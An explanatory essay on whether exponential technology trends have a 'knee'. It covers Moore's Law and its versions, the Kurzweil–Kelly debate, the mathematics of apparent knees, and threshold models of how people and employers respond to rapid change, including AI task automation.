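# Smooth curves and knees: how rapid technological change is read, and how people respond to it

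## What an exponential trend is and what people mean by a knee

An exponential trend is growth by the same percentage in each equal period. Several measures of technology have roughly followed such trends for decades. The best known is the number of components on a computer chip. Some writers say an exponential trend has a "knee", a point where slow, barely visible growth gives way to explosive change. Others say the curve has no such point. They disagree partly about the mathematics and partly about what the curve is supposed to measure.

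In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2005) wrote that exponential growth starts out almost unnoticed, "but beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". He thought information technology was just beginning to reach this point. He illustrated such growth with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. After seven more doublings, the pads cover the whole lake and his fish have died.

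As soon as the book appeared, readers objected that an exponential curve has no knee, and the lake example shows what they meant. The pads multiplied 128-fold while the owner was away, but they had also multiplied 128-fold over the previous seven doublings, when the patch was too small for him to care about. The plant kept doubling at the same rate throughout. Kurzweil's chapter also contains a milder description of the knee, as the stage at which a trend "becomes noticeable", which describes the observer's perception. When pressed, Kurzweil (2006) agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the growth is smooth and said the explosion is in its consequences.

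### Doubling time and the log axis

A quantity on an exponential trend takes a fixed time to double, its doubling time. If $x_0$ is the starting value and $T$ the doubling time, the value after time $t$ is

$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

Growth is exponential when it continues at a constant percentage rate, whether that rate is high or low. A quantity that grows 41 percent a year doubles in about two years, and one that grows 2 percent a year doubles in about 35.

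Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log_2 x = \log_2 x_0 + t/T$, a straight line with slope $1/T$. This is why people who work with such trends like to draw them on a log axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential trend is straight on such an axis, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

Moore's Law is an exponential trend that can be plotted. Gordon Moore was research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he forecast that the number of components per chip would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 in 1975. Ten doublings from 64 components give 65,536, so the plot can start at 64 in 1965.

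On an ordinary (linear) chart of these eleven numbers, ten centimetres high and with one centimetre of width for each year, the line starts a tenth of a millimetre above the bottom in 1965. It reaches 3 millimetres by 1970, just over a centimetre by 1972 and five centimetres by 1974, then climbs the other five in the last year. Most people would say that it bends in 1971 or 1972. On a log axis of the same height, the same numbers form a straight line that rises one centimetre every year, with no bend. The bend on the linear chart is an apparent knee, meaning one that moves when the axes or the end date change. If the chart had stopped in 1970, the line would have seemed to bend about 1967. Moore used a log axis for his chart, while Kurzweil marked his knee on a linear one.

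### The versions of Moore's Law

People use the name Moore's Law for several different claims, and whether "the" trend has sped up or slowed down can depend on which claim they mean.

Moore's 1965 claim was about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, which need not be the largest number that anyone could build. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them, but a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a flaw, and the maker has to throw flawed chips away. Moore put the cheapest number at about 50 and said that it had been doubling roughly every year.

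Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) revised the pace to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore also changed what he charted, from the chips that were cheapest per component to the most complex chips available. Mollick (2006) noticed that Moore left out all chips from 1965 to 1968 because they fell well short of what the factories could have made. Including them would make the line much less regular. The omission was reasonable for Moore's purpose of charting the limit of what was commercially available, but readers who took the chart as a record of chips in general saw a smoother history than the real one.

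According to Moore, the 18-month version of his law came from a colleague at Intel, who combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work. "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years," Moore said in an interview that Tuomi quotes. The 18-month figure describes processing speed, but in the 1990s writers began to apply it to price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. These quantities can change at different rates. In Mollick's example, Intel's 486 processor went from 20 to 41 million instructions per second between 1989 and 1991 with no change in its transistor count.

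| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | about 1,000-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chips | 2 years | 32-fold |
| "18 months", speed | Processing speed | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| "18 months", price | Computing power per dollar | 18 months | about 100-fold |

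Even specialists mix up doubling times. In *More on Moore's Law*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Brenner (2001) discussed a chart the magazine had printed. The chart's line for Intel processors doubled every 26 months, but the caption implied 18. Over ten years, doubling every 26 months gives about 25-fold growth, while doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold.

Sources disagree about whether the 1965 forecast came true. Mollick calls it quite accurate. Tuomi calls it wrong because the chip Moore relied on in 1975, a 16,384-bit memory device that Intel soon withdrew, did not have 65,000 components. Tuomi seems to be right about the chip, but Moore's own chart puts it at about 32,000 components, so on a trend that doubles every year the forecast was off by only one year in ten. Fortune (2024) reported that transistor counts were no longer doubling even every two years, as transistors approached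 the size of atoms.

### Senses of "knee"

The unabridged Webster's dictionary of 1971 defines a knee as "an abrupt change in direction in a curve", especially one close to a right angle. By the 1910s, electrical engineers were using the word for the point where the iron in a magnetic circuit nears saturation, after which more current adds little magnetism. Engineers also came to use it more generally for the point of diminishing returns, where a further increase no longer brings enough benefit to justify it. People who tune computer systems look for this kind of knee. These curves go from steep to nearly flat, while Kurzweil's goes from nearly flat to steep, so the engineers' reasons for treating the knee as special don't apply to his curve.

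A geometric definition, which covers both directions, puts the knee at the point of greatest curvature, where the drawn line turns most sharply. On an exponential curve, this is where the line climbs at about 35 degrees, which happens in 1971 in the ten-centimetre drawing of Moore's forecast. But the angle of a drawn line depends on the chart's proportions. Doubling the chart's height moves the point of greatest curvature to 1970, exactly one doubling time earlier, though the numbers are the same.

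This complaint is much older than the argument about Kurzweil. In the preface to their 1943 textbook *Treatment of Experimental Data*, Worthing and Geffner objected to authors who found significance in a "so-called knee" when its location depended on the scales they had chosen for the axes. The objection applies to knees that somebody has found by looking at a chart, but not to every knee. The saturation of iron is a physical fact, and an engineer can define a point of diminishing returns from actual costs and benefits without a chart.

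### Trend breaks and jumps

Growth rates do change, and a log axis makes this visible because a change of slope there means that the doubling time has changed. A trend break is a lasting change in slope, so the ratio of the new figures to the old trend keeps growing or shrinking each year. A jump is a one-off rise well above what the past trend predicted, whether or not the growth rate changes afterwards. If the rate stays the same, the series runs parallel to its old line on the log axis, a fixed multiple above it.

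Moore's 1975 speech shows how a break in a trend can be forecast from its causes. Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, and the remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less of the surface. Area accounted for 4.3 doublings, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6, making about 16 doublings in 16 years. Moore believed that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without it, the other two factors yield a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years he announced.

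Moore correctly predicted the new rate but was wrong about when it would begin. Mollick explains that the type of memory chip Moore had counted on turned out to be sensitive to natural background radiation and failed, so the slope changed almost at once instead of over five years.

This break would not be visible on a linear chart. Under Moore's revised forecast, the count still curves upward, from about 65,000 in 1975 to several million within ten years. If the chart had the same proportions as before and ended in 1985, a reader would place the knee around 1980, when the forecast slowdown is already complete, and would see no change in the late 1970s, when the growth rate halves.

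The transistor count of Intel's Celeron processor jumped in 1998. According to Tuomi, the version launched in June had 7.5 million transistors, and one launched a couple of months later had 19 million. At a two-year doubling time, that increase would have taken more than two and a half years. The added transistors were memory, which Intel had moved onto the same piece of silicon as the processor, so the jump doesn't mean the processor became two and a half times as good.

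### Capability, use and response

The Celeron case points to a wider problem with charts of technological progress, which often mix capability, use and response. Capability is how good a technology is, measured for example in components per chip or calculations per second. Use is the number of users, machines or units sold. Response is what people, firms, markets and governments do about the technology, such as the prices they pay for shares, the laws they pass and the plans they change. Use and response overlap, since buying a computer is also a response to computers, but the distinction is still useful.

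A chart can date a product by when it became available or by how many units makers shipped, and the two dates can be years apart. Memory chips of 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that shipment volume might place them in 1983. At Moore's later pace of one doubling every two years, that seven-year gap is three and a half doublings, enough to change whether the line on a chart is straight or bent.

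Kurzweil separates use from response when he discusses the internet. In the mid-1980s the network had only tens of thousands of nodes, and sceptics doubted that it would ever amount to much, but the number was doubling every year, which implied tens of millions a decade later. This growth was a trend in use. Share prices were a response, and between 1997 and 2000 they rose far beyond what even exponential growth could justify, then crashed. By Kurzweil's account, adoption of the internet and online commerce grew smoothly through both the boom and the bust. If his data are right, a chart of share prices from those years has several sharp bends that don't appear in a chart of adoption on a log axis.

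## The view that an exponential curve has no knee

Patel, one of the readers who objected to Kurzweil's knee in September 2005, wrote on his blog, "Exponential curves do not have knees." The apparent knee always appears near the right-hand edge of the chart, so viewers think it has only just happened. Patel searched for others who had noticed this and found one, the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who had remarked that for almost any issue the knee "occurred in the recent past", with flat-looking history before it. Jurvetson added that if the data were plotted again in five years, the knee would have moved forward by five years.

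In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis plotted one exponential function four times, expanding the vertical scale each time. A reader might put the knee at time 70 in the first plot, but by the fourth it appeared at time 7. Modis concluded that nobody can single out a region of the curve, because it grows at the same percentage rate everywhere. Kurzweil's knee is then only a level that most observers would call high, which Modis considered a source of bias. Later in the article, he had the same difficulty dating the start of the world's population explosion. He chose 1950, but noted that some historians would say the middle of the seventeenth century.

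Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, extended the argument to the singularity, the profound transformation of human capability that Kurzweil expected in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium, Kelly argued that a linear chart of an exponential trend seems to shoot straight up at whatever date the chart ends. He concluded that the singularity is "a phantom that will materialize anytime you observe exponential acceleration retrospectively".

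Kelly later added a set of drawings by Philip Winston. In the first, the curve seems to turn vertical 30 years from now. The next drawings extend the same curve ten years at a time. With each extension, the stretch that had looked vertical sinks towards the bottom of the chart, and a new stretch on the right looks vertical. If the trend doubles every two years, ten more years make the chart's top value 32 times larger, so the old peak is 3 percent of the way up. The final drawing uses a log axis, which turns the curve into a straight line.

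### Why no date is special

A short proof backs up these pictures. Take the formula for an exponential trend with doubling time $T$ and look at it $s$ years later:

$$x(t+s) = x_0 \cdot 2^{(t+s)/T} = 2^{s/T} \cdot x(t)$$

Shifting an exponential curve along the time axis is the same as multiplying its height by a constant. If the height doubles every two years ($T$) and the shift is ten years ($s$), the constant is 32. Someone who counts components ten years from now in batches of 32 will draw the same chart as someone who counts them singly today.

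Suppose a rule could find the knee from the shape of the whole curve, and its answer didn't depend on the units. Applied to $x(t)$, the rule gives some date. Applied to $32\,x(t)$, it must give the same date, because only the units have changed. But $32\,x(t)$ is also $x(t+10)$, the original curve moved ten years to the left, so the rule must give a date ten years earlier. The rule can't give both dates, so no such rule exists.

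The proof requires a constant growth rate. An anonymous commenter on Patel's blog offered $e^{2x} - e^{x}$ as an exponential expression with a definite knee at $x = -\ln 2$, whatever the scale. That point is the lowest on the curve, so changing the scale does not move it, but the proof does not cover this expression, which combines two exponentials and has a changing growth rate.

A more serious limit comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which considers growth of the form $\dot{A} = kA^r$, where $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ grows. Growth is exponential only if $r$ is exactly 1, which economists call a "knife-edge" case. If $r is even slightly larger, $A$ reaches infinity at a finite date, and changing the units doesn't move that date. According to the paper, exponential growth looks this improbable only if one assumes this formula and a random value of $r$. Even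 so, the proof can't show that a particular technology is growing exponentially, which only data can do.

### Where the apparent knee falls

People still see a bend on a linear chart, and they can calculate where it will be. Take a square chart that covers $W$ years, with a vertical axis that starts at zero and a last data point in the top right corner. Let $k = \ln 2 / T$ be the growth rate, and measure time and height as fractions of the chart, $u$ and $v$. The curve is then

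$$v = e^{-kW(1-u)}$$

and its slope on the page is $p = kWv$. Its curvature is

$$\kappa = \frac{v''}{(1+v'^2)^{3/2}} = kW \cdot \frac{p}{(1+p^2)^{3/2}}$$

This is largest when $1 + p^2 = 3p^2$, so when $p = 1/\sqrt{2}$, which is the 35-degree climb of the geometric definition. Solving for the date puts the knee at a distance

$$d = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{2}\,kW)}{k}$$

before the end of the chart. The calendar doesn't enter into the formula, only the growth rate and the length of the chart. If two charts have the same length and one ends five years later, its knee is five years later too, just as Jurvetson predicted. If the second chart keeps the old starting date instead, the knee moves a little less. On a trend that doubles every two years, extending a 20-year chart to 25 years moves it from year 13.4 to year 17.8.

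The next table uses the same two-year doubling time. Its third column gives the result of Kneedle, an algorithm for finding knees in data such as measurements of computer performance.

| Length of chart | Knee by greatest curvature | Knee by Kneedle | Height at greatest curvature, as a share of the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | year 13.4 | year 14.4 | 10% |
| 30 years | year 22.2 | year 23.2 | 7% |
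| 40 years | year 31.4 | year 32.4 | 5% |

So the same trend appears to bend in year 13, 22 or 31, depending on when the data ends. The bend in year 13 is invisible on the 40-year chart. If that chart were ten centimetres high, the line in year 13 would be a hundredth of a millimetre above the bottom.

*Deep Learning Approach for Knee Point Detection on Noisy Data* (Fok and Ye, 2024) describes how Kneedle works. It smooths the data, rescales them to fit a 1-by-1 square and looks for the points furthest from the diagonal. On an exponential curve, the furthest point is where the plotted slope equals 1. This always comes half a doubling time after the point of greatest curvature, which is why the two columns differ by one year throughout. So two people with the same data and chart can disagree about the knee if they define it differently.

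The Kneedle point has a practical meaning because the diagonal is roughly the forecast of someone who correctly predicts the final value but expects steady progress towards it. On the 20-year chart, this forecaster expects 72 percent of the final value by year 14.4, but the actual figure is 14 percent, the worst shortfall of the period. *Kurzweil @ Microsoft* (2005), a blogger's report of a talk by Kurzweil, describes how such disappointment leads people to declare a technology dead. The blogger drew the same exponential data over a long and a short period. On the long chart, everyone notices the growth at about point 9 of the time axis, while the short chart shows only a technology falling behind its straight-line forecast. But the date of the worst shortfall also depends on which final value the forecaster had in mind, so this knee, like the others, isn't a property of the trend itself.

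Fok and Ye wanted a knee that did not depend on the units, so they rescaled the data to fit a square before measuring curvature. They acknowledge that rescaling moves the knee. In their example, an S-shaped curve, rescaling reduces the greatest curvature from 3.74 to 3.31 and shifts the knee to the left. The method removes the effect of units by measuring everything against the range of the data. On an exponential trend, that range depends almost entirely on the last data point, so the knee still moves whenever new data arrive.

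Statisticians have a similar problem when they sort data into groups. They often choose how many groups to use by plotting the remaining error against the number of groups and looking for an "elbow" in the curve. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) argues that the angle of the bend has no meaning because the two axes measure different things, and that rescaling the axes may change where people see the elbow. Its test plots look much alike whether the data form three clear groups or are spread evenly, so a visible elbow is weak evidence that the data contain real groups.

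### A pace without a date

Patel had also called exponential curves "scale-free", and a commenter, Keith Duggar, corrected him. A function such as $1/x$ is scale-free in the strict sense, because stretching the horizontal axis changes only its height. Stretching the time axis of an exponential changes its growth rate, so an exponential does have a scale. That scale is its time constant, the time it takes to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), which is about 1.44 doubling times.

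Duggar was right, but the time constant is a length of time. A forecaster can use it to work out how long the next doubling will take, but that time is the same every year, so the constant can't mark any particular year as the start of something.

In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a centre for research on technology policy, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but it takes about 70 years to double, and the saver never experiences a "wealth explosion". A 700-year chart of the account would look the same as a 20-year chart of a chip trend that doubles every two years, because both cover about ten doublings. The account's chart would have an apparent knee around year 470. A 50-year chart would show no knee, because a chart must cover slightly more than one doubling time to include the curve's point of greatest curvature. The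 chip trend seems explosive and the savings account tame because people watch both for about the same number of years and see far more doublings in the chip trend.

Duggar's $1/x$, written as $1/(t_0 - t)$, describes hyperbolic growth. Unlike an exponential, it has no fixed doubling time, because it doubles whenever the time remaining until $t_0$ halves. It also has a special date, $t_0$, when it reaches infinity, whereas an exponential has no special date. Kelly confused the two curves when he took up a chart from Kurzweil's book.

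### The dispute over the log-log chart

Kurzweil's chart *Countdown to Singularity* plots how long ago major events in the history of life and technology happened against how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line. Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), complained that the chart "cheats" because it stops about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis but wondered why the singularity wasn't already imminent.

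Kelly reprinted Drum's chart and argued that it would have looked the same from almost any date, so if Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was due that year.

Kurzweil replied to Drum by email and to Kelly in print. In the reply to Kelly, he called the extension "utterly invalid". He maintained that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear and the other axis logarithmic, and only after checking that the technology won't run into a limit. A log axis that measures time before the present can't extend into the future. He had meant the chart to show only that change had sped up in the past.

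Kurzweil is right about the axes. An exponential becomes a straight line only when the time axis is linear, so Kelly was mistaken to write that it does so on a log-log chart. A straight line on log-log axes is a power law. On this chart, the gap after each event is very roughly a fixed fraction of the time between that event and the chart's "now". If the fraction is a quarter, an event 10,000 years ago is followed by another after 2,500 years, an event a century ago after 25 years, and an event a month ago after about a week, which is Drum's result. The gaps shrink toward zero as "now" approaches, so the line describes hyperbolic growth, and its special date is the year that the chart's maker used as zero.

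This also weakens Kelly's Franklin example. If the gaps between events were closing in on 2005, then Franklin, using the same events up to 1800, would have seen the gaps level off at about 50 years, and his chart would have bent. The example still works if the straight line comes from the way people choose milestones. Someone listing milestones in any year may well remember many recent events and few ancient ones, so the gaps in Franklin's own list could have closed in on 1800. Modis, who compiled the data Kurzweil used, gives some reason to suspect this. Only one of his sources covered the whole period with dates. He supplied the dates for another himself and guessed a further set outright. The rest covered limited periods, with milestones that specialists had picked from their own fields.

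*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) adds that statistical error makes it almost impossible to estimate a reliable singularity date from such long-run data. Its example, similar to Kelly's, is Charlemagne predicting a singularity from data up to the year 800.

Drum's objection holds up better than Kurzweil's reply suggests. Drum extended the line only through the 30 years up to 2005, which a log axis of past time can show, and major inventions did not arrive weekly in those years. If the line is a law of progress, its prediction failed. Kurzweil avoids this by treating the line as a summary of the past, but then the chart can't support a countdown. He does allow forecasters to extend charts with linear time and a log vertical axis, but an exponential trend has no bend on those charts.

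### When a particular level matters

The proof assumed that the choice of units is arbitrary, and critics of the knee allow an exception where it isn't. In a French children's riddle much like Kurzweil's lake, a water lily doubles in size every day and will smother a pond in 30 days. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves him one day. A fraction of a pond is not an arbitrary unit, because at 1 the pond is fully covered. If the owner needs five days to clear the plant, he has to start by day 25, when it covers about 3 percent of the pond. Day 25 is special because of the size of the pond and the time the owner needs.

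A slope can matter in the same way if it has natural units. A debt that grows by 5 percent a year has no knee, but if the borrower's income stays the same, the yearly interest eventually exceeds it. After that, the borrower can't stop the debt from growing. Counting in euros instead of dollars changes the interest and the income by the same factor, so the date when this happens stays the same.

If some level $L$ matters, an exponential trend that starts at $x_0$ reaches it after

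$$t_L = T \log_2 (L/x_0)$$

Misjudging the level $L$ changes this date fairly little. If a trend doubles every two years, misjudging $L$ by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than seven years. Mistakes about the doubling time can be worse when the level is far away. If $L$ is 1,000 times the present value, the trend reaches it in 15 years with the 18-month version of Moore's Law and in 20 years with the two-year version.

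Modis's threshold, the level that most observers would call high, is of this kind, but it depends on their opinion rather than on a physical limit like the pond's. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis suggests tying the knee to the point where an S-curve begins to fall below its early exponential path. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly, that smooth growth becomes explosive when it reaches "transformative levels", also needs a value for $L$. The exponential curve can't provide that value, so it has to come from what people can do with the technology at that level that they couldn't do before.

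## The view that the knee lies in the consequences

Kurzweil's example of a transformative level is the internet. In his 2006 reply to Kelly, he recalled that the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, went from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in one year, then to 40,000 and 80,000, and only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20 million, 40 million and 80 million. The two stretches look identical on a log axis, but the second had far greater consequences.

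The growth itself could have been smooth, since ten yearly doublings turn 10,000 nodes into about 10 million. The increases did get larger, though, from 70,000 nodes in the first stretch to 70 million in the second.

But the example shows only that the later consequences were larger, which is true of any exponential trend. If the consequences had grown in proportion to the number of nodes, they too would have doubled every year, with no knee. Some people instead value a network by how many pairs of users it can connect, which grows roughly as the square of the number of users. That value would have quadrupled every year, which is still exponential growth. The consequences can have a knee only if there is a threshold, a level of the technology at which people start doing something they did not do just below it.

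### Candidates for the threshold

In a September 2005 discussion on Patel's blog, amitp (2005), a commenter called Mark put the knee where a technology begins to affect the daily life of most people in the developed world. He thought the internet reached this point some time between the first magazine covers about the "information superhighway" and 2000. He admitted that such a knee "eludes formalism" and was a shaky basis for predictions.

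In one respect it is less arbitrary than he feared. "Most people" means more than half the population, which is not an arbitrary unit, so a survey could find the year regardless of the chart's axes. But the year depends on what "affect" means, since first use, weekly use and dependence at work would each give a different one. A survey can also find the year only afterwards, and predicting it would require knowing what price or quality will lead most people to use the technology. Another commenter, Gordon, suggested in 2012 looking for a point of no return, after which people can no longer, in practice, reverse a change.

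Jurvetson denied that exponential curves have knees, but he thought society was crossing a threshold. In *Accelerating Change and Societal Shock*, Jurvetson (2004) wrote that disruptive shifts had once been generations apart, now fell within a single career and would eventually fall within the life of a product. The threshold depends on how the time between shifts compares with the length of a working life. If shifts come 50 years apart, many people can train once and retire before the next one, but if they come every 15 years, most have to retrain two or three times.

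A steady exponential trend doesn't produce this result on its own. If every tenfold improvement counts as a disruptive shift, the shifts come at equal intervals. They get closer together only if the growth rate rises, or if a shift is a fixed amount of progress instead of a fixed multiple. Jurvetson relied on Kurzweil, who measured progress by amount and estimated that the next 20 years would bring as much of it as the whole 20th century. In the comments under his post, Jurvetson added that people adopt technology more slowly than it changes, which makes their adoption "a governor on accelerating change".

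Kevin Drum, who had attacked Kurzweil's chart in 2005, held a version of the same view six years later. Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, quotes Drum's prediction that artificial intelligence would go from 10 percent of a human brain to 100 percent and "seem like it came from nowhere". A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, or about five years if Moore's Law doubles capacity every 18 months and 6.6 years if it does so every two years. That is quick, but anyone who had measured the first 10 percent would have had several years' notice, so Drum was describing how the change would seem to people who hadn't been measuring.

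### From a threshold to a date

Suppose that people respond when a capability reaches the level $C^*$. If it starts at $C_0$ and grows at the continuous rate $k$, the response comes at

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(C^*/C_0)}{k}$$

This is the earlier formula for reaching a level $L$, written with the growth rate instead of the doubling time. The date does not depend on the choice of axis or units.

Suppose a machine can do a task for $1,000 and a person can do it for $10, and the machine's cost halves every year. To match the person's price, the machine has to become 100 times cheaper, which takes $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, years. It costs $15.63 after six years and $7.81 after seven. If buyers look only at price, all the work moves from the person to the machine as soon as the machine is cheaper.

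The machine's cost falls smoothly through year 6.6, but the person's sales drop to zero at that point. Buyers pay $10 per task until the crossing and then a price that halves every year, so their spending starts to fall without a jump. They save nothing on the day they switch, $5 per task a year later, and $7.50 after two years. People who look at different consequences can therefore disagree about how sudden the crossing was.

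Small differences between people spread the crossing over time. If some people charge $20 for the task and others $5, those who charge $20 lose their work after 5.6 years and those who charge $5 after 7.6. Someone who halves her price keeps her work for one more year, as does someone whose buyers distrust the machine and switch only when it costs half as much as she does.

The formula also assumes that the trend continues until it reaches $C^*$. If the machine's cost stopped falling at $12, it would never reach $C^*$, even though the machine would be 83 times cheaper than at the start. Frase raised this objection to Drum, using an example from the novelist Charles Stross. Around 1950, people extrapolated the rising speed of transport, but speeds levelled off and the big improvements came in information technology instead.

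### Many thresholds

Most technologies have many uses, and each use has its own threshold. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, and machines double in capability once a year for 20 years. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the 20 doublings, machines take over five tasks a year, and the total rises in a straight line. If instead eighty of the thresholds fall within two of the doublings and the other twenty are spread evenly over the rest, machines take over eighty tasks in those two years and about one a year in the other eighteen.

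| Thresholds | Tasks taken over in years 1–9 | In years 10–11 | In years 12–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 5 a year | 5 a year | 5 a year |
| Eighty packed into two doublings | about 1 a year | 40 a year | about 1 a year |

In the second case, machines do ten tasks after nine years and ninety after eleven. No choice of axis removes this knee, because it comes from a count of tasks per year. Yet the machines improve at the same rate in both cases.

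In general, the number of thresholds crossed in a year is

$$n = g \cdot \rho$$

where $g$ is the number of doublings a year and $\rho$ is the number of thresholds per doubling at the level the technology has reached. A rise in $g$ is a trend break, which shows on a log axis. A rise in $\rho$ does not show on any chart of the technology. To see it coming, a forecaster has to study the tasks and what people require before they hand them over.

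"Evenly" here means that each doubling contains the same number of thresholds. If the thresholds instead stood at equal steps of capability, half of them would fall in the last doubling and a quarter in the one before. Machines would then take on 50 tasks in the final year and 25 in the year before. The total would grow in proportion to capability, with only an apparent knee, until the tasks ran out.

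Thresholds are likely to cluster where tasks share a requirement. For example, many jobs may need the same degree of reliability or the same change in the law. Some people's thresholds also depend on how many others have already switched, so a few early adopters can lead the rest to switch.

Estimates for AI show how little anyone knows about the clustering. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. He measured the gap in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a system with the quality of its algorithms. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the report, he put the gap between one and nine factors of ten, most likely around four.

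At the low end of Davidson's range, one factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so 80 percent of the tasks lie almost as close together as in the packed example. At the high end, nine factors of ten are about 30 doublings, so the tasks are spread more thinly than in the even example. The range therefore includes both a sharp knee and no knee, even if we know exactly how fast effective compute will grow.

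### A test with real tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for such clusters directly. They gave 41 language models more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work then made over 60,000 judgements of the answers. An answer succeeded if a manager would accept it without edits.

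The title names two patterns. In a crashing wave, models go within a short period from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, then do the same for longer tasks. In a rising tide, they improve more gradually on tasks of all lengths at once. To tell the two apart, the researchers measured how steeply success falls as tasks take longer for a human:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} T$$

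Here $p$ is the chance of success, $T$ is the time a person needs, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to the data. A strongly negative $\beta$ means a crashing wave. The fitted $\beta$ was $-0.27$, so if models succeed at 60 percent of tasks of one length, they succeed at about 53 percent of tasks ten times as long. In earlier data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, $\beta$ was $-1.08$, so the same increase in length would lower the success rate from 60 percent to about 34 percent.

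The difference in slope affects how sudden progress feels to a worker. In the new data, the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. At that pace, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length would take almost eight years to climb from 20 to 80 percent with the flat slope, and two years with METR's slope.

Mertens and colleagues think the slopes differ mainly because the tasks do. METR used software and research tasks, many of which have a definite right answer, while most office work is more open-ended. They checked three other explanations. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed its slope, and errors in the estimated task times would have to be implausibly large to account for the gap. Pooling different models did not explain the flat slope either, because the curves for single models were also much flatter than METR's. But their tasks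 came with all the necessary information in the prompt, and the models were told to answer in 700 words or fewer. Work that involves going through files or dealing repeatedly with colleagues is largely missing, and its thresholds could be closer together.

Even if models improve gradually, many tasks can reach the same threshold within a few years. Suppose that employers hand a task to a model only when 90 percent of its answers are usable. Nearly all the tasks in the study take a person between six minutes and five days, a range of about ten doublings in length. If the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, the five-day tasks reach the threshold only 2.3 years after the six-minute ones. Differences between occupations add about as much again, since average success ranged from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation and repair, and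 at the same pace legal work would need about 2.2 years to close that gap. Nearly all the tasks would still reach the threshold within about five years of each other, which is less time than success on tasks of one length takes to rise from 20 to 80 percent. So the study is good evidence that models improve gradually on each kind of task, but weaker evidence that employers will respond gradually. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured what models can do, not what firms have adopted.

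### The argument from unpredictability

Others defend the knee by arguing that people respond to technology unpredictably, so its effects could turn sharply at any time even if the technology improves smoothly. Kurzweil's explanation of the word "singularity" is close to this view. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outside observer has difficulty seeing past, because he thought the transformation would be so profound that people before it would struggle to see what came after. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he also agreed that the singularity would not be a discrete event.

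A change can be hard to foresee even if it happens gradually. Jurvetson noted that the United States in 1900 had 144 miles of paved road, and that most Americans lacked a telephone, a bathtub and reliable electricity. Few of them could have described life in 2000, though the changes took a century. A new tax that takes effect on a date everyone knows is sudden but easy to foresee.

The argument removes one reason for expecting a smooth response. A forecaster who expects the response to be smooth because the technology is smooth assumes a link between the two, and if nobody can predict the response, nobody knows that the link exists. But an unpredictable response may still turn out smooth, and the argument doesn't show when a knee would come or whether people would speed the technology up or hold it back.

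Observers disagree even about which way people will react to rapid technological change. Antoine Vekris, a researcher who commented on Jurvetson's post, pointed to Europeans' refusal of genetically modified crops and to users who could not keep up with their email, and thought such resistance might bend the exponential curve. The philosopher Max More also expected people and institutions to dampen technical change. In a 2021 exchange, two people who worry about AI and had thought about it for years expected opposite reactions to it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written that by the time extremely powerful AI arrives, "probably everyone is already freaking out". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that governments had not reacted to Covid in anything like the way such forecasts assume.

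Unpredictable timing can also make a sudden change look gradual in a forecast, because the forecast averages over the possible dates. Suppose that a profession will switch to machines all at once, and that a forecaster considers the switch equally likely in each of the next ten years. The average forecast is then a straight line, with 10 percent of the profession switched after one year, 50 percent after five and 100 percent after ten. But in each of the ten possible futures, the share jumps from zero to 100 percent and is never 50 percent.

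The same beliefs are better reported as the chance that the switch comes in the next year, if it hasn't come yet. This chance is 10 percent at the start, 20 percent after five quiet years and 50 percent after eight. In this example, the risk of a sudden change grows with each quiet year, and the quiet years are not evidence that the change will be gradual.

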